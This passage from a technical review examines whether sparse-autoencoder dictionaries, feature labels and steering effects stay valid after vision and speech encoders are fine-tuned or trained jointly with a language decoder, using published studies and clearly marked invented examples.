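Good scores on these checks don't prove that a dictionary's directions mean anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions.

In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common, while the fourth, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43%. A dictionary for the driving assistant could likewise reconstruct street scenes well without a direction for anything rare.

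The team then trained dictionaries on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model, and compared them with three controls. The first fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained everything else. The second let the directions move, but kept each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. The third fixed the read-in weights, which determine when each latent fires, and trained the directions. The table gives results for one layer and one kind of SAE (BatchTopK, which picks the highest scores across a batch instead of within each input):

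| Dictionary | FVU | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Score for editing single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.148 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.430 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Read-in weights fixed at random | 0.525 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering others. The dictionary with nearly random directions scored as well as the fully trained one. Its latents were also about as easy to describe. When another language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would fire, its accuracy was 0.88 for the nearly random dictionary and 0.90 for the trained one.

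A random dictionary can do well partly because, among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The parts that remain trainable can also learn to combine random directions into a good reconstruction.

Across the study's main tables, trained dictionaries had significantly better reconstruction than the controls in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better single-latent probes in only 21 and better edits in 20. Reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), therefore distinguishes trained dictionaries from controls better than probes or edits do, although random directions could still produce an FVU of 0.43. The share of dead latents is much less informative because it was 0.1% for trained dictionaries and at most 1% for controls with a fixed part.

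To use the control on a changed encoder, the developers first train a dictionary with random, fixed directions on the original encoder, using the same data and settings as the real one. They then run both dictionaries on the changed encoder. Suppose that before joint training, FVU was 0.20 for the real dictionary and 0.45 for the control, and that afterwards the values are 0.60 and 0.61. The learned directions now reconstruct the encoder's activations barely better than random ones, so the developers should stop using the old labels.

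Overlap also needs the control, because if fine-tuning barely changes the encoder, even a random dictionary will activate mostly the same latents as before. An overlap of 0.80 for the real dictionary and 0.79 for the control would show that the activations are similar, but wouldn't be evidence that the latents represent concepts. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running all three controls, with several random seeds where possible, and judging the gap on each measure separately instead of looking for a single pass or fail result.

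Most of this evidence comes from language models. The team also compared trained and random dictionaries on CLIP, but only by looking at the images that activated each latent. Trained latents were sometimes clearer than random ones at two of the four layers and often ambiguous at the other two.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in DINOv2 that fire on every ImageNet category within a broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on nothing outside it. They measured coverage, the number of categories that activate a latent divided by the number in the smallest group containing them all. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE latents had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors.

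Trained vision dictionaries can therefore clearly outperform a random control on a suitable measure. However, only about one in a thousand latents pass, and a latent that fires on a single category automatically has a coverage of 1. Olson and colleagues' random vectors also had no trained parts, which makes them easier to outperform than Korznikov and colleagues' controls.

### An old dictionary on an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP

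Morelli and colleagues report the most direct test of an old dictionary on a changed vision encoder. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 latents, 16 of them active per image, on the output of CLIP ViT-B/16, a single vector of 512 numbers. Then they fine-tuned the encoder and a linear classifier on ImageNet for ten epochs and applied the unchanged dictionary to the fine-tuned encoder's output.

| Measure | Original CLIP | After fine-tuning |
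|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| FVU of the original dictionary | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| Feature overlap | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Feature entropy | 2.63 | 2.67 |

An overlap of 0.19 means about 3 of the 16 latents active on an image were still active after fine-tuning, or about 5 if the paper divides by all the latents active on either encoder. The paper's definition is ambiguous, but on both readings most of the latents active on a typical image changed. The paper doesn't report the overlap expected by chance, so some of the remaining overlap may come from latents that fire on nearly every image.

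Entropy, which is higher when activation is spread more evenly over the dictionary's latents, hardly changed, so someone monitoring only entropy would have missed the problem.

The encoder may have kept its knowledge of images even though the dictionary failed. Ordinary fine-tuning of this kind raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3%. With the original text classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 68.2% to 63.6%. Morelli and colleagues took the accuracies after fine-tuning from earlier work, so they may come from a different training run than the FVU of 1.28. They still suggest that old probes can remain useful after fine-tuning that makes a dictionary fail. A text classifier can still work when activations change because it only has to rank the right category first, without reconstructing the whole activation as a dictionary must.

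The study doesn't include a random-dictionary control, but this matters little because the old dictionary's FVU was 1.28, which is worse than predicting the same average vector for every image.

### What an FVU above 1 implies

In a simple case, even a large rotation of the encoder's directions away from the dictionary's can't by itself raise FVU above 1. This claim and the arguments that follow are inferred from the definition of FVU, and Morelli and colleagues did not test them.

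Take a dictionary with one latent, whose direction $d$ has length 1. Every original activation is a multiple of it, $x = a\,d$, and $a$ averages zero over the images. The dictionary reconstructs $x$ perfectly as $(d\cdot x)\,d$. Now suppose training rotates the direction by an angle $\theta$ to $d'$, so the activation becomes $y = a\,d'$. The reconstruction is $a\cos\theta\,d$, and the squared error is

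$$\lVert a\,d' - a\cos\theta\,d\rVert^2 = a^2(1-\cos^2\theta) = a^2\sin^2\theta$$

Dividing the average error by the variance, which is the average of $a^2$, gives

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \sin^2\theta$$

A rotation of 30 degrees gives an FVU of 0.25, 60 degrees gives 0.75 and 90 degrees gives 1. It can't go higher.

The same limit of 1 applies to a dictionary with many latents, as long as the activations average zero and each latent gets the score that minimizes the total error. Setting every score to zero would give an FVU of exactly 1, so the best scores can't give a higher one. An FVU of 1.28 therefore means that the activations have an average the dictionary can't reconstruct, that the dictionary activated the wrong latents or gave them the wrong scores, or both.

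A shifted average raises the error without raising the variance. Suppose training adds a vector $m$ to every activation, at right angles to the dictionary's direction. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \sin^2\theta + \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. With a rotation of 60 degrees, a variance of 1 and a shift of length 0.73, FVU is $0.75 + 0.53 = 1.28$. These inputs are invented, but they show that the reported value doesn't require an extreme rotation.

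Wrong latents raise the error by adding directions that aren't in the activation. If a frame's activation is $(1, 0)$ and the dictionary activates only a "brake light" latent with direction $(0, 1)$ and a score of 0.8, the reconstruction is $(0, 0.8)$ and the squared error is $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. An all-zero reconstruction would have an error of 1. The wrong latent can activate because the read-in and write-out matrices are separate, and training the encoder can disrupt the match between them.

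The two causes can also occur together. A shift changes each latent's score by the same amount on every image, which can push the same few latents into the top 16 every time. But a shift is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CKA ignores any vector added equally to all activations, and it still fell to 0.40. Morelli and colleagues did scale the activations to length 1 before calculating CKA, so a shift could have lowered it somewhat. Multiplying all activations by the same factor can't be the cause, because the dictionary, as they write it, has no bias terms, so doubling an activation doubles its reconstruction and leaves FVU unchanged.

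Morelli and colleagues describe an FVU above 1 as worse than a "zero-vector baseline", but their formula uses the average activation as the baseline. Predicting zero for every image gives an FVU of $1 + \lVert\bar y\rVert^2/\sigma^2$. If the average activation is large, that FVU could be well above 1.28.

The driving assistant's developers can test which cause applies to their encoder. They subtract the changed encoder's average activation from each activation, add the original encoder's average, and run the dictionary again. If FVU falls sharply, the shift in the average caused a large part of the error. They can also keep the latents the dictionary selected and recalculate their scores to minimise the error. A large improvement means those latents' directions are still useful and the scores were wrong. If neither step helps much, the selected directions no longer fit.

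### An old dictionary on CLIP with learned prompt tokens

Lim and colleagues tested a much gentler kind of adaptation. They trained their dictionary, PatchSAE, on the second-to-last layer of the same CLIP model, using patch vectors and the vector that summarises the image. They then applied it to versions of CLIP adapted with MaPLe, which keeps CLIP's weights frozen and adds trainable vectors, called prompt tokens, to the inputs of the first few layers of the image and text encoders. Patch activations can still change, because the encoder's layers mix information from the prompt tokens into the patches.

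The team had MaPLe versions for 11 datasets, each trained on a few examples from half of the classes. For each class, the team found the latents that fired most often before and after adaptation. The table gives the average number per trained class that stayed near the top, dropped out or were new, along with the change in accuracy:

| Dataset | Stayed | Dropped out | New | Accuracy, trained classes | Accuracy, other classes |
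|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% | 69.3% → 68.4% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% → 73.8% | 67.2% → 68.2% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% → 75.2% | 53.4% → 55.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% → 73.1% | 62.4% → 55.8% |

On Flowers102, accuracy on the trained classes rose by almost 32 percentage points while the top latents hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connected existing features to the right classes. MaPLe can do this easily because it also trains prompt tokens in the text encoder, which can change the vector for a flower's name without changing how the image encoder represents the flower.

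EuroSAT was the exception, with about four new top latents per class. Its satellite images look least like the photographs the dictionary was trained on, and some of the new latents were specific to their class. So frozen weights didn't guarantee stable latents once training had added new inputs.

These counts would miss smaller changes. Lim and colleagues used separate cut-offs for high and low activation, based on the top 50 and top 100 latents, so a latent that moved only slightly down the ranking didn't count as dropped. Counting over a whole class also hides changes on individual images.

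Their main evidence that the dictionary transferred is a classification test. They kept only the most active latents for each class, set the rest to zero, and measured accuracy. Accuracy was similar whether they chose the latents using the original or the adapted image encoder. This supports using the dictionary to find important latents on the adapted model, but the test doesn't measure the dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on that model.

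### Why the two results are compatible

Morelli and colleagues updated every weight in the image encoder over ten passes through more than a million images, about 400,000 training steps. This can change the direction that represents a concept throughout the encoder. MaPLe kept the original weights and trained a small number of added vectors on a few examples per class, so it is less surprising that the old directions still fit after its training.

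The studies also differ in which layer they examine and how they measure change. Morelli and colleagues apply their dictionary to the encoder's final output, which the classification loss acts on directly, while PatchSAE uses an earlier layer. Morelli and colleagues calculate overlap between the 16 latents active on each image, while Lim and colleagues count the latents that are frequently active across a class. An encoder could score 0.6 on the first measure and still show almost no change on the second if the latents that enter or leave the active set are mostly the weaker ones.

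Because of these differences, the gap between the studies can't be attributed entirely to frozen weights. Running PatchSAE on a fully fine-tuned CLIP at the same layer would separate the causes, but Lim and colleagues leave full fine-tuning to future work.

### No test found after joint training with a decoder

A limited search of papers published since January 2025 found no study that tested a frozen vision encoder's dictionary, unchanged, after training the encoder jointly with a language decoder. The closest work uses SAEs to compare a model's features between stages of training, a method called model diffing. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SAEs as particularly effective for this.

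*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts with dictionaries from a language model and trains them further on the activations of its multimodal version, using 50,000 image-question pairs. Dictionaries trained only on text positions had the lowest fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and stayed closest to the originals. Those trained on image positions rotated more in the early layers, which the paper attributes to the gap between the connector's output and the language model's usual activations. The result doesn't show whether an old encoder dictionary would remain valid, because these dictionaries describe the decoder's activations and were trained further instead of being held fixed.

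Morelli and colleagues' result can't be applied directly to joint training either. Their dictionary reads CLIP's single image vector, whereas a decoder such as LLaVA's receives patch vectors. They also trained the encoder to sort images into 1,000 categories. Training it with a decoder to answer many kinds of question could preserve more of the original features or change them in other ways.

The driving assistant's developers can fill this gap for their own encoder with little computation. Morelli and colleagues needed 56 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to store activations for the whole ImageNet training set. At that rate, storing activations for 50,000 dashcam frames would take a little over two minutes per checkpoint, though a larger encoder with hundreds of patch vectors per frame would need more time and storage.

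## Checking that a feature's label and its effect on the decoder still hold

A dictionary can reconstruct a changed encoder's activations perfectly and still have the wrong labels. For example, a dictionary might have two latents, "red traffic light" with direction $(1,0)$ and "brake light" with direction $(0,1)$. If joint training swaps the directions the encoder uses for these two features, the reconstruction error stays at zero, but an alert triggered by the "red traffic light" latent now fires for brake lights.

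A label can also stay correct while the rest of the model starts using the latent differently. Lim and colleagues, for example, found that adaptation mostly connected existing features to new classes. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024) gives a small example from GoogLeNet, an image classifier. It uses TCAV, the share of a class's images for which a small step towards a concept raises the class's score. After fine-tuning on 100 generated tiger pictures, TCAV for tigers and the concept "orange black and white" rose from 0.66 to 1.0. A rise was likely because the pictures were built around such colour concepts.

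The driving assistant's developers therefore need to check what activates each latent now, and what the decoder does when they change it.

### Why a matching direction isn't enough

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several dictionaries from different random seeds on the same layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP and paired their latents by direction. Li then removed a latent's contribution from the encoder, separately removed its partner's, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the first change's squared size.

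12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed in three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. As a control, Li kept every direction but shuffled the read-in weights so that latents fired on the wrong patches, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

The encoder was the same throughout, so these percentages don't measure the effect of fine-tuning. But the developers can adapt the method. An old latent has the same direction on both encoders, so only its scores can differ. If $s_i$ is its score on patch $i$ with the original encoder and $s'_i$ its score with the changed one, then

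$$\text{score change} = \frac{\sum_i (s'_i-s_i)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Suppose the red-light latent scored 2, 1, 0 and 0 on four patches before training and 1, 1, 1 and 0 afterwards. The score change is $2/5$, or 0.4, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. Doubling every score would give a change of 1, even though the latent would still fire on the same patches. The cosine between the two lists of scores distinguishes these cases, since it is 1 for the doubled scores and 0.77 for the first example.

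This calculation takes little enough compute to run on every latent, and it shows which ones to examine first. In Li's experiments, a similar comparison at the edited layer predicted the result at the encoder's output with 23 to 34 errors per 2,560 pairs. But those pairs passed through identical later layers. Joint training changes the later layers, the connector and the decoder, so stable scores don't guarantee a stable effect on the decoder.

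### The label check

The developers can test the labels as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of labelled latents from the original dictionary, and add every latent that an alert uses.
2. Run a new, varied pool of images through the changed encoder and the old dictionary. For each latent, collect the images that activate it most and some that activate it moderately.
3. Do the same with the original encoder and the same pool.
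4. Show each set of images to a judge with the old label, hiding which encoder produced it, and ask which images fit.
5. Give some sets a label borrowed from another latent, to find out how often the judge accepts a wrong one.

The sample has to come from the original dictionary because some latents may have stopped firing. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), which studies text models, notes that concepts suppressed by fine-tuning can't be seen from a single checkpoint. Moderate activations matter because an alert's threshold may be well below a latent's highest activations. For example, the 16 frames with the highest activations could all show red traffic lights, while most frames just above the threshold show brake lights.

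The percentage of images that fit a label is an old measure, which *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) calls the unit's precision. The developers might count a label as correct if at least 75% of the images fit. These results, for 200 latents, are invented:

| Images and label | Share of labels that fit |
|---|---|
| Original encoder, old label | 82% |
| Changed encoder, old label | 61% |
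| Either encoder, borrowed label | 6% |

The original encoder's result serves as the baseline because 18% of the labels didn't fit even before training, so the developers can't attribute to training all of the 39% that don't fit afterward. After subtracting the 6% that the judge accepts by mistake, the changed encoder keeps $(61-6)/(82-6)$, or 72%, of the original encoder's agreement. With 200 latents, the standard error of each percentage is at most about 3.5 points.

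Automatic labels can be inaccurate even before the encoder is fine-tuned. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) cites a user study of CLIP-Dissect, a program that labels neurons automatically. In that study, about 55% to 80% of the descriptions fitted their neurons, and 20% to 30% of neurons had no simple label.

A model can replace the human judge if the developers check a sample of its decisions against people's. They shouldn't build the judge on the fine-tuned encoder, because fine-tuning could then affect both the images and the judgement.

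Checking that a latent's top images resemble each other doesn't replace checking its label. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, scores a latent by how similar the images that activate it are. In a study with 1,000 questions, people were asked which of two latents was more focused, and their answers matched the score 82.8% of the time. But if fine-tuning switches a latent from red traffic lights to brake lights, its images may resemble each other as much as before, even though the old label is wrong. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) instead measures how often a concept appears among a latent's top images, which could test the old label directly.

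### Studies that relabelled a network after fine-tuning

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tracked 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. When a version trained on objects was fine-tuned to recognise scenes, 139 units (54%) kept the same concept. When a version trained on scenes was fine-tuned to recognise objects, 135 (53%) did. One unit switched from detecting hair to detecting dogs early in fine-tuning.

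Only 54% of the labels stayed the same, but some of the changes may be noise in the labelling. If the method gave the same label twice for only 80% of units in an unchanged network, about two-thirds of the reproducible labels would have survived.

Dorszewski and colleagues relabelled the neurons of CLIP, DINOv2 and a third vision transformer after fine-tuning the models to classify bird species or blood cells. They used CLIP-Dissect, which finds the images that activate a neuron most and uses a separate CLIP model to choose the best match from 20,000 words. Because the separate CLIP model doesn't change, this method doesn't require the studied encoder to stay aligned with a text encoder.

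After fine-tuning, the late layers had fewer distinct labels. Training on blood cells increased the share of neurons labelled with colours and textures, and reduced the shares for objects and living things. Training on birds shifted CLIP's late layers strongly towards living things but hardly changed DINOv2's categories.

These totals can hide changes in individual neurons. A layer could have 50 animal neurons before and after training without any neuron keeping its label. The team published its models and labels, so someone could count how many neurons kept their labels with little extra work.

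Fine-tuning can also make features clearer. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) found that average latent activations for breast scans with and without a mass were further apart in the fine-tuned model than in the pretrained one.

None of these studies trained the encoder jointly with a language decoder, and a limited search found no study that relabelled an encoder's neurons or latents after such training.

### The effect check

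Checking a feature's effect requires intervening on the feature as well as labeling it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did both for units in a scene classifier. The four units whose removal most damaged the classifier's recognition of ski resorts detected things typical of ski resorts.

For a multimodal model, the outcome of this test is the decoder's text. Pach and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a dictionary for layer 22 of the model's CLIP encoder. They set one latent to a chosen value on every patch, rebuilt the patch vectors from the dictionary and passed them to the connector as usual.

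To insert a concept, they raised its latent and gave LLaVA ten prompts unrelated to the concept, such as a request to invent a holiday. To suppress a concept, they set its latent to a negative value and asked LLaVA to describe images. They tested 100 latents, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. For comparison, they steered with a difference in means, which is the average activation on images with a concept minus the average on images without it.

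| Result | One latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content remained | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents were about as effective as the difference in means at changing the concept and did much less damage to the rest of the answer. In a separate test, LLaVA had to name an image in one word. When the image was blank, raising a latent increased the CLIP similarity between that word and the latent's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between them.

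Even so, more than half of the attempts to insert a concept failed on at least one criterion. Pach and colleagues report that some latents detect a concept but have no clear steering effect. They also report that raising a "golden retriever" latent can produce text about any dog. A latent that doesn't steer the assistant after joint training may never have steered it, so the developers also need steering results from before that training.

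The developers also need to repeat the test on the original assistant. Suppose 40 of 100 latents steer the original assistant and 28 of those 40 steer the changed one. If only 36 of the 40 succeed in the repeat test, training accounts for about 8 of the 12 failures.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) took two useful precautions when they steered LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model, inside its decoder. They had a language model score coherence separately from the steering effect, and both scores correlated strongly with people's judgements. They also compared their results with random directions, and found that directions derived from text steered the model's handling of images no better than random ones.

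An intervention's effect may be too weak to change the wording of an answer. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both how often the target concept appears in the output and a "logit boost", which measures the size of the effect inside the model. The driving assistant's developers could similarly record how much raising the red-light latent increases the probability of "stop".

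### Whether LLaVA's encoder was frozen

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder was frozen. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) describes a frozen encoder as the common design, citing the papers on the original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5. According to an earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues trained their dictionary on the pretrained CLIP and attached it to LLaVA only when generating answers. The dictionary therefore matched the encoder exactly, so the steering results don't show what happens after an encoder changes.

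It is less clear whether CLIP's weights changed when LLaVA-NeXT was trained. Rajaram and colleagues say its developers fine-tuned the Vicuna decoder "alongside" CLIP in end-to-end training, which suggests that they did. Anyone reusing a CLIP dictionary on a LLaVA model can compare the encoder's weights with the ones OpenAI released. If the weights are identical, the latents will have the same activations for the same image, but their effect on a different decoder still needs to be checked. If the weights differ, the dictionary's reconstruction and labels should be checked first.

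On a changed encoder, the developers should also intervene in a slightly different way. Replacing each activation with the dictionary's reconstruction would discard everything the dictionary misses, and after training that could be most of the activation. They can instead change only the latent's own contribution. If $y$ is the new activation, $d_k$ the latent's direction, $s_k$ its current score and $\alpha$ the desired score, the edited activation is

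$$y' = y + (\alpha - s_k)\,d_k$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the latent's contribution, and a higher value strengthens it.

If the old latent no longer steers the assistant, the developers can calculate a new difference-in-means direction from the fine-tuned encoder's activations on frames with and without a red light. If the new direction steers the assistant, the decoder still responds to information about red lights at that layer, and the old latent's direction is out of date. If the new direction also fails, the decoder may no longer respond to that information there, or the intervention may be too weak, or strong enough to disrupt the model.

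### When the decoder compensates for the encoder

Even a latent with the right label and a measurable effect may explain only part of an answer, because the decoder can do some of the processing usually done by the encoder. Takishita and colleagues tested whether this happens in several LLaVA-style models with CLIP encoders. They used 567 images of people and six kinds of animal, with 2,840 marked body parts, such as a cat's ear.

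At each patch of a body part, they applied the decoder's output layer to its internal activations, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. They scored the correct word by

$$1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and kept the best score among the part's patches. First place scores 1. In a vocabulary of 32,000 words, third place scores 0.89, which is also about the average for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA across the seven categories.

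The team then stopped the patches of each body part from exchanging information with the rest of the image. They did this in the encoder, the decoder or both:

| Where the exchange was blocked | Effect on LLaVA 13B's score |
|---|---|
| Decoder only | slightly lower |
| Encoder and decoder | much lower |
| Encoder only | much closer to normal than with both blocked |

The decoder mostly reads information already in the patch vectors when the encoder is normal, but it can recover much of the missing context by itself when the encoder is impaired. Blocking only the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers made almost no difference to LLaVA 13B. The models with smaller decoders recovered less.

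Takishita and colleagues found that blocking the last 18 layers did almost as much damage as blocking all 24, so leaving the first six intact helped very little. This suggests that layers 7 to 18 do more of the visual work that the decoder can't replace, although the paper attributes that work to the first six.

The encoder was frozen in these models, and the team impaired it artificially without any retraining. The experiment therefore shows that a decoder can compensate for a weakened encoder, but not that joint training shifts processing from the encoder to the decoder. Joint training could still cause such a shift, because it rewards correct answers regardless of which part of the model produces them. Chen and colleagues' probes are consistent with this, since they recovered object information downstream of the encoder in two jointly trained models. An encoder's activations can also be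 a poor guide to its importance. In Eagle-X5, leaving out the encoder whose effective rank had halved reduced performance the most.

Suppose the driving assistant's original encoder has a latent for "light that controls this lane". After joint training, the decoder might determine which light controls the lane by comparing patches, and the latent might stop firing without making any answers worse. Or the red-light latent might stay accurate while the decoder relies on the stationary cars ahead.

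Compensation also makes removal tests harder to interpret. If the developers remove the red-light latent and the assistant still says "stop", the decoder may have ignored the latent all along, or it may have used the cars as a substitute once the latent was gone. They can test this with frames in which the cars are hidden. Invented results might look like this:

| Assistant and frames | Accuracy with the latent | Accuracy without it |
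|---|---|---|
| Before joint training, cars visible | 90% | 60% |
| After joint training, cars visible | 92% | 88% |
| After joint training, cars hidden | 89% | 62% |

The last row shows that the decoder still depends on the latent when the answer can't be inferred from the cars. The middle row alone would suggest that the decoder has almost stopped using the latent. If accuracy in the last row had stayed near 89%, the developers would have to look for the red-light information elsewhere, such as in other latents or in the vectors that some models pass to the decoder from earlier encoder layers.

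Researchers can repeat the intervention at the connector's output and at the image positions in the decoder, but in the decoder they have to intervene at an early enough layer. In LLaVA-NeXT, Rajaram and colleagues found that setting all image positions to zero after layer 12 of the decoder had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions, probably because the model had already moved the information it needed to the text positions.

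## Running the same checks on speech and audio encoders

Suppose the driving assistant also has a microphone, and its developers have fitted two probes to the speech encoder, one that detects sirens and one that tells the driver's voice from a passenger's. If they fine-tune the encoder, they can compare each old probe with a refitted one and measure a dictionary's FVU, as they did for images. They need to interpret the results more carefully, though, because many speech encoders are trained only to transcribe words, and a siren occupies a stretch of time instead of a region of an image.

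### Which audio models freeze the encoder

Recent audio models are built in different ways. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses the frozen encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The team first tried feeding the language model short pieces of raw sound without an encoder, but the model wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording. *Spatio-Temporal Audio Language Modeling for Dynamic Sound Sources* (2026) also freezes the encoder in its model, which answers questions about moving sounds.

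The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage that trains the audio encoder while the language model stays frozen. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) describes a speech recogniser whose encoder and language model train together only from a late stage onward.

| Model and stage | Encoder | Connector | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Audio-Native Speech Recognition* | frozen | trained | frozen, with trained adapters |
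| *Spatio-Temporal Audio Language Modeling* | frozen | trained | frozen, with trained adapters |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni, stage 5 | trained | trained | frozen |
| NIM4-ASR, late joint stage | trained | trained | trained |

A "frozen" encoder can still change during a training stage. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) freeze the encoder while the language model learns to use its output, but keep training a separate copy on transcription. They swap in the newer copy whenever its CKA with the last version used drops below a threshold. Anyone fitting an interpretability tool to such a model needs to know which version of the encoder the final model uses.

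*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) measured how freezing part of a model affects its error rate when it learns new languages. Qwen3-ASR 0.6B reached an error rate of 18.2 when the whole model was trained, 21.0 with the encoder frozen, and 19.6 with the decoder frozen. Freezing hurt accuracy far more in models without a decoder that attends to the whole recording. Parakeet's error rate was still 53.5 after training with a frozen encoder, hardly better than before.

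How much freezing the encoder hurts performance also depends on the task. *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training the audio encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B clearly beat freezing it. This is plausible because an encoder is unlikely to learn the traces that speech synthesis leaves until it is trained to detect fakes.

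Developers can also fine-tune the encoder by itself before connecting it to the language model. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) reports that this took less compute and worked better than training the two together later. If the encoder then stays frozen, the tools built on it need checking only once.

*Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of adapting Canary-Qwen, an NVIDIA model with an 810-million-parameter speech encoder, to children's speech. It scores each method by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

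| What the team trained | WER |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.30% |
| The whole encoder, and nothing else | 13.97% |
| Encoder, connector and decoder adapters together | 10.95% |
| Small adapters inside the encoder, and nothing else | 9.16% |
| Encoder adapters first, then everything together | 9.05% |

Training 4.3 million adapter parameters worked better than training all 810 million encoder parameters. The adapters don't change the encoder's original weights, but they do change the output of every layer, so the encoder's activations may differ even when a developer reports that the original weights were frozen.

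An older result made freezing look like the safe choice when data is scarce. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Pre-trained Audio Encoders in the Low-Resource Condition*, attached small prediction networks to Whisper's encoder and trained on 1% of the usual data for each task:

| Task | Base, frozen | Base, fine-tuned | Small, frozen | Small, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (WER, lower is better) | 26.43% | 62.00% | 20.27% | 44.68% |
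| Spotting keywords (accuracy) | 96.79% | 93.12% | 96.62% | 97.31% |
| Recognising the speaker's intent (accuracy) | 67.04% | 41.92% | 57.63% | 72.24% |

Fine-tuning made speech recognition much worse in both models, even with 10% of the data, but it improved Whisper-small's performance on the other two tasks. The team took its training settings from a benchmark designed for frozen encoders, and those settings may have been too aggressive for updating one. The models also had no language decoder, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

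### What training on transcripts discards

A model trained only to transcribe speech gains nothing from telling voices apart, because the transcript is the same whoever speaks. Ignoring differences in how speakers pronounce a word can even help it. The same applies to background noise. Training on questions about images rewards keeping more kinds of information, because the questions cover colours, positions, printed text and much else.

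However, training doesn't have to remove speaker information. In *Normalization through Fine-tuning*, Wang, Yang and Yuan (2025) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder pretrained on untranscribed recordings, to classify the tones of Mandarin syllables. Tones are patterns of pitch, and women's voices are higher on average, so the speaker's sex can make tones harder to classify. In the fine-tuned model, the activations for male and female speakers formed separate groups in the first layer but had mixed by the last.

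When the team trained a model on tone and sex together, the speaker groups remained separate in the last layer, and tone accuracy was 95.42%, against 95.95% for tone alone. The model could therefore keep the speaker information with almost no drop in tone accuracy, but it did so only when the training loss included sex. Both models were trained with a classification loss rather than on transcription.

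The choice of layer also matters, even before fine-tuning. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) found that speaker probes on the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 did worse than probes on a network with random weights. If a speaker probe fails on those layers after fine-tuning, it may have failed before fine-tuning too. In Yang and colleagues' study, a frozen Whisper-small identified 23% of speakers from its last layer and 55% from a weighted mix of all its layers, with 10% of the training data. Whisper was trained with transcripts, and its middle layers seem to distinguish speakers better than its last layer.

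Speech encoders can also retain information about noise. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) cites Whisper-AT, a system that identifies background sounds from the frozen Whisper encoder. A siren probe on Whisper is therefore reasonable, although further training on transcripts could weaken it.

### Words and phones, layer by layer

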